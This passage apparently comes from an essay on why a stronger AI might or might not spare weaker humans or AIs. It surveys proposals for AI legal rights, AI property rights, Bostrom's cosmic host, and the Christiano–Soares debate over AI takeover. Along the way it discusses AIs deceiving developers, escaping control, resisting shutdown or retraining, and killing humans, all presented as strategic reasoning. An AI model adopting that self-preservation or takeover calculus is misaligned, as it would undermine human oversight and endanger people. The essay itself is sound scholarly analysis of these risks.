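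In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett suggests giving AI agents legal freedoms instead of relying only on control. An AI with its own goals might deceive its developers or try to escape, but it would have less reason to do either if it could pursue those goals openly within the law.

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib develop a similar idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that present law puts humans and human-level AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by attacking, regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Companies want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and the AI wants to prevent this.

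Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Courts could then enforce many small contracts between humans and AIs, and a side that attacked would lose the profits from future ones. No court could enforce a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, because a breach might leave nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein also think that giving AIs a right not to be shut down would not prevent conflict, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would help AIs only at humans' expense.

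In a simplified example, each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does. But if future trade adds 4 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, raising it to 7, keeping the peace is better for a side that thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do the same.

This result does not hold when the gap is large. If the AI can safely get 5 by attacking, and human work matters so little to it that trade adds only 1, peace is worth only 4, so it should attack. Salib and Goldstein think humans will have something useful to sell for longer than many people expect, but they do not claim that these rights would prevent every conflict.

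Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would have a reason to leave human property alone if many of them owned property under the same legal system as humans. If some AIs seized human property, every AI would have to wonder whether its own would be taken next, and might stop investing. This reason for restraint would hold even if humans produced nothing and lived entirely off what they own.

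Assadi compares this with Alaska, whose total wealth, apart from federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to remove Alaskans' rights and could easily defeat them in a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust American property rights afterwards.

Suppose AIs own 99 per cent of everything and humans own 1 per cent. If the AIs took the humans' share and divided it in proportion to their existing wealth, each would become about 1 per cent richer. Each would lose on average if the theft raised its own chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point. The less humans owned, the smaller the added risk needed to deter the AIs. If humans owned only a billionth of everything, an increase of one in a billion would be enough.

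But the AIs might not see taking property from humans as a precedent for taking it from each other. They could agree that only AIs may own property, just as humans take land from animals without thinking their own houses are less secure. Assadi replies that AIs differ greatly from one another, so the natural dividing line need not be between humans and AIs, especially if both work in the same organisations. Large, sophisticated companies also share a legal system with people who sell ice cream on the beach, and do not usually rob them.

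Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI becomes dominant and so has no equals to worry about, or if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly. But Assadi doubts that even a shared enforcer like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* would make coordination perfect, since a less sophisticated side might be unable to check the enforcer.

Human conquests give the argument mixed support. The British left some Indian royal houses with their lands until 1948. Andrew Jackson's government removed the Cherokees from their land despite treaties. Assadi thinks this made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened the wars that followed. But the United States won those wars and kept the land, so it may still have gained more than it lost.

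Assadi's clearest example of profitable expropriation is Tasmania. Rising seas had cut its people off from Australia about 12,000 years before European colonists arrived, and they had lost most of their technology. The colonists came suddenly, found no authorities to negotiate with, killed many of the inhabitants and moved the survivors to a penal colony.

Two civilisations that meet across forty light years are closer to the Tasmanian case than to Alaska's, because they share no laws, markets or organisations. The neighbour might still worry about its reputation, but only if it had other neighbours that could hurt it or leave. If it broke a promise to the first AI, those neighbours might flee or refuse to disarm as soon as they heard.

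### Stronger observers

The stronger agent may be weaker than another it has never met. It could then benefit from a general rule that the strong spare the weak. But it gains by following the rule itself only if its conduct affects how a still stronger agent treats it.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes how that could happen. The cosmic host is an agent or group of agents whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might include advanced civilisations, gods, or beings running a simulation that contains us. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite or extremely large.

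The host might influence places it cannot reach. Suppose the neighbour cares about something in a region the host controls, and the host treats that thing well only if it predicts that the neighbour shows restraint towards the weak. If the neighbour knows this, it has a reason to show restraint even though no signal will ever pass between them. The neighbour might also come within the host's reach later.

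Bostrom accepts that the host's members might be uncoordinated, or even at war, and that humans know little about what the host would want. Some reasons for obeying it may also depend on ignorance, because a civilisation that learned more about its own position might find that it had nothing to fear. Bostrom also suggests moral reasons to respect the host's norms, but these would not move an agent that cared only about resources.

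The essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* breaks Bostrom's argument into five successive assumptions. Distant civilisations must be rational in some useful sense, be able to coordinate, have stable preferences about the wider universe, and have preferences that give others reason to comply. A superintelligence must also be able to discover those preferences. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be only 17 per cent.

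The essay also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because many parties expect one another to follow it. If a rule exists only because one party can impose it with almost no loss to itself, the others are obeying that party. A dominant civilisation might impose a rule that protects the weak, but it could just as easily impose one that lets it take whatever it likes.

The neighbour has to compare what observers would do after each of its choices, as in Dam's model of unobserved agents. Giving up the star is justified only if conquest would raise the neighbour's chance of losing everything by more than one in 300, the same threshold as for a threat of vacuum decay.

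Suppose the stronger AI has a 10 per cent chance of meeting a superior. If 5 per cent of superiors would destroy it only if it had conquered the weaker one, and 1 per cent only if it had not, conquest raises its risk of destruction by 0.4 percentage points, and it should spare the weaker one. If the second figure were 2 per cent, the increase would be 0.3 points and it should attack. Nobody could estimate the aims of unknown superiors precisely enough to distinguish these cases, so the possibility of being judged by one is a poor reason to give up a whole star.

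The possibility of being tested in a simulation could still give an AI good reason to make a much smaller sacrifice. In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that someone might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won an easy victory, and reward those that behave kindly. If sparing humans took a billionth of an AI's resources, and passing such a test would be worth as much as everything it owned, then a chance of just over one in a billion that it was being tested would justify sparing them. Tests that rewarded cruelty would cancel this reason only if they were almost exactly as likely. Soares finds such arguments relatively implausible but does not rule them out.

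### Slight regard for the weak

Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them. It could use the energy stored in living things, and if it enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze. It might also kill humans to stop them from building a second superintelligence that could threaten it.

Christiano replied that the gain from killing humans would be tiny, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed them. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on preserving nature and helping strangers. An AI might easily care that much about the civilisation that created it.

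Yudkowsky made a similar calculation but concluded that the small size of the sacrifice helps only if the AI wants to leave Earth its sunlight. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, the same fraction as $77 of a $170 billion fortune. A billionaire with that fortune does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. There are also far more than 2.2 billion possible ways to spend $77, so the fortune could not cover most of them.

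Christiano's argument still holds despite this objection if an AI is more likely to care about a civilisation it has dealt with than about a random use of its resources. Soares thinks that giving an AI even a little of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. The AI might care about something resembling humans and replace humans with a version it preferred. Similarly, people who want to protect nature might redesign it to remove wild animals' suffering.

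The two also disagree about the danger of leaving survivors. Soares argues that removing humans would probably be easier than watching them well enough to stop every attempt to build a rival, especially since they would be trying to defeat the surveillance. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion added that it would still have enough resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every human.

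Soares's point is stronger when the survivor is itself a superintelligence. If the neighbour left the first AI as much light as the Earth receives, it would give up one part in 660 billion of the output of its 300 stars. But if the first AI had a one-in-a-million chance of evading the neighbour's guards and destroying one star's worth of industry, the expected loss would be about 2,200 times larger than the loss of light. The two losses would be equal if the neighbour reduced that chance to about one in 2.2 billion.

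A wider gap could make this possible, because the neighbour might understand the first AI well enough to predict any plan it could make. At a smaller gap, watching the first AI might be so difficult that the neighbour would destroy it even if it slightly preferred to preserve it. Alternatively, the neighbour might switch the first AI off and keep a copy, which would need no guards while it was not running.

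Slight regard for the weaker party may also fail to protect it if the stronger is in a hurry. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at about 50 per cent, and thought the most likely cause was a conflict between powerful AIs. Saving a few days would barely change how much AIs could own in total, but it might decide which of them owned it. An AI might also want the Earth specifically, or dislike humans.

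### What changes as the gap widens

A larger technology gap weakens the reasons that depend on the weaker party being useful. The others depend on different facts.

| Reason for restraint | As the gap widens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Weakens | The weaker party's output being worth more than its land and energy |
| Continuing revenue | Weakens | The stronger party being unable to replace its subjects |
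| Property and precedent | Holds unless the stronger party loses all its equals | Those equals seeing the weaker party's treatment as a guide to their own |
| Stronger observers | Holds | How superiors would respond, and whether the stronger party can rule them out |
| Slight regard | Holds, and becomes easier to act on | The stronger party caring about this particular weaker party |

The reasons for sparing the first AI that hold are likely to protect only a small share of the resources. If the neighbour would give up at most a billionth of its own resources to let the first AI survive, it could still give it about 660 times as much light as the Earth receives. Leaving it a whole star would take over three million times that limit. The first AI might therefore improve its chances of survival by offering to give up its star and live on a planet's worth of light, somewhere the neighbour could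 easily watch it.
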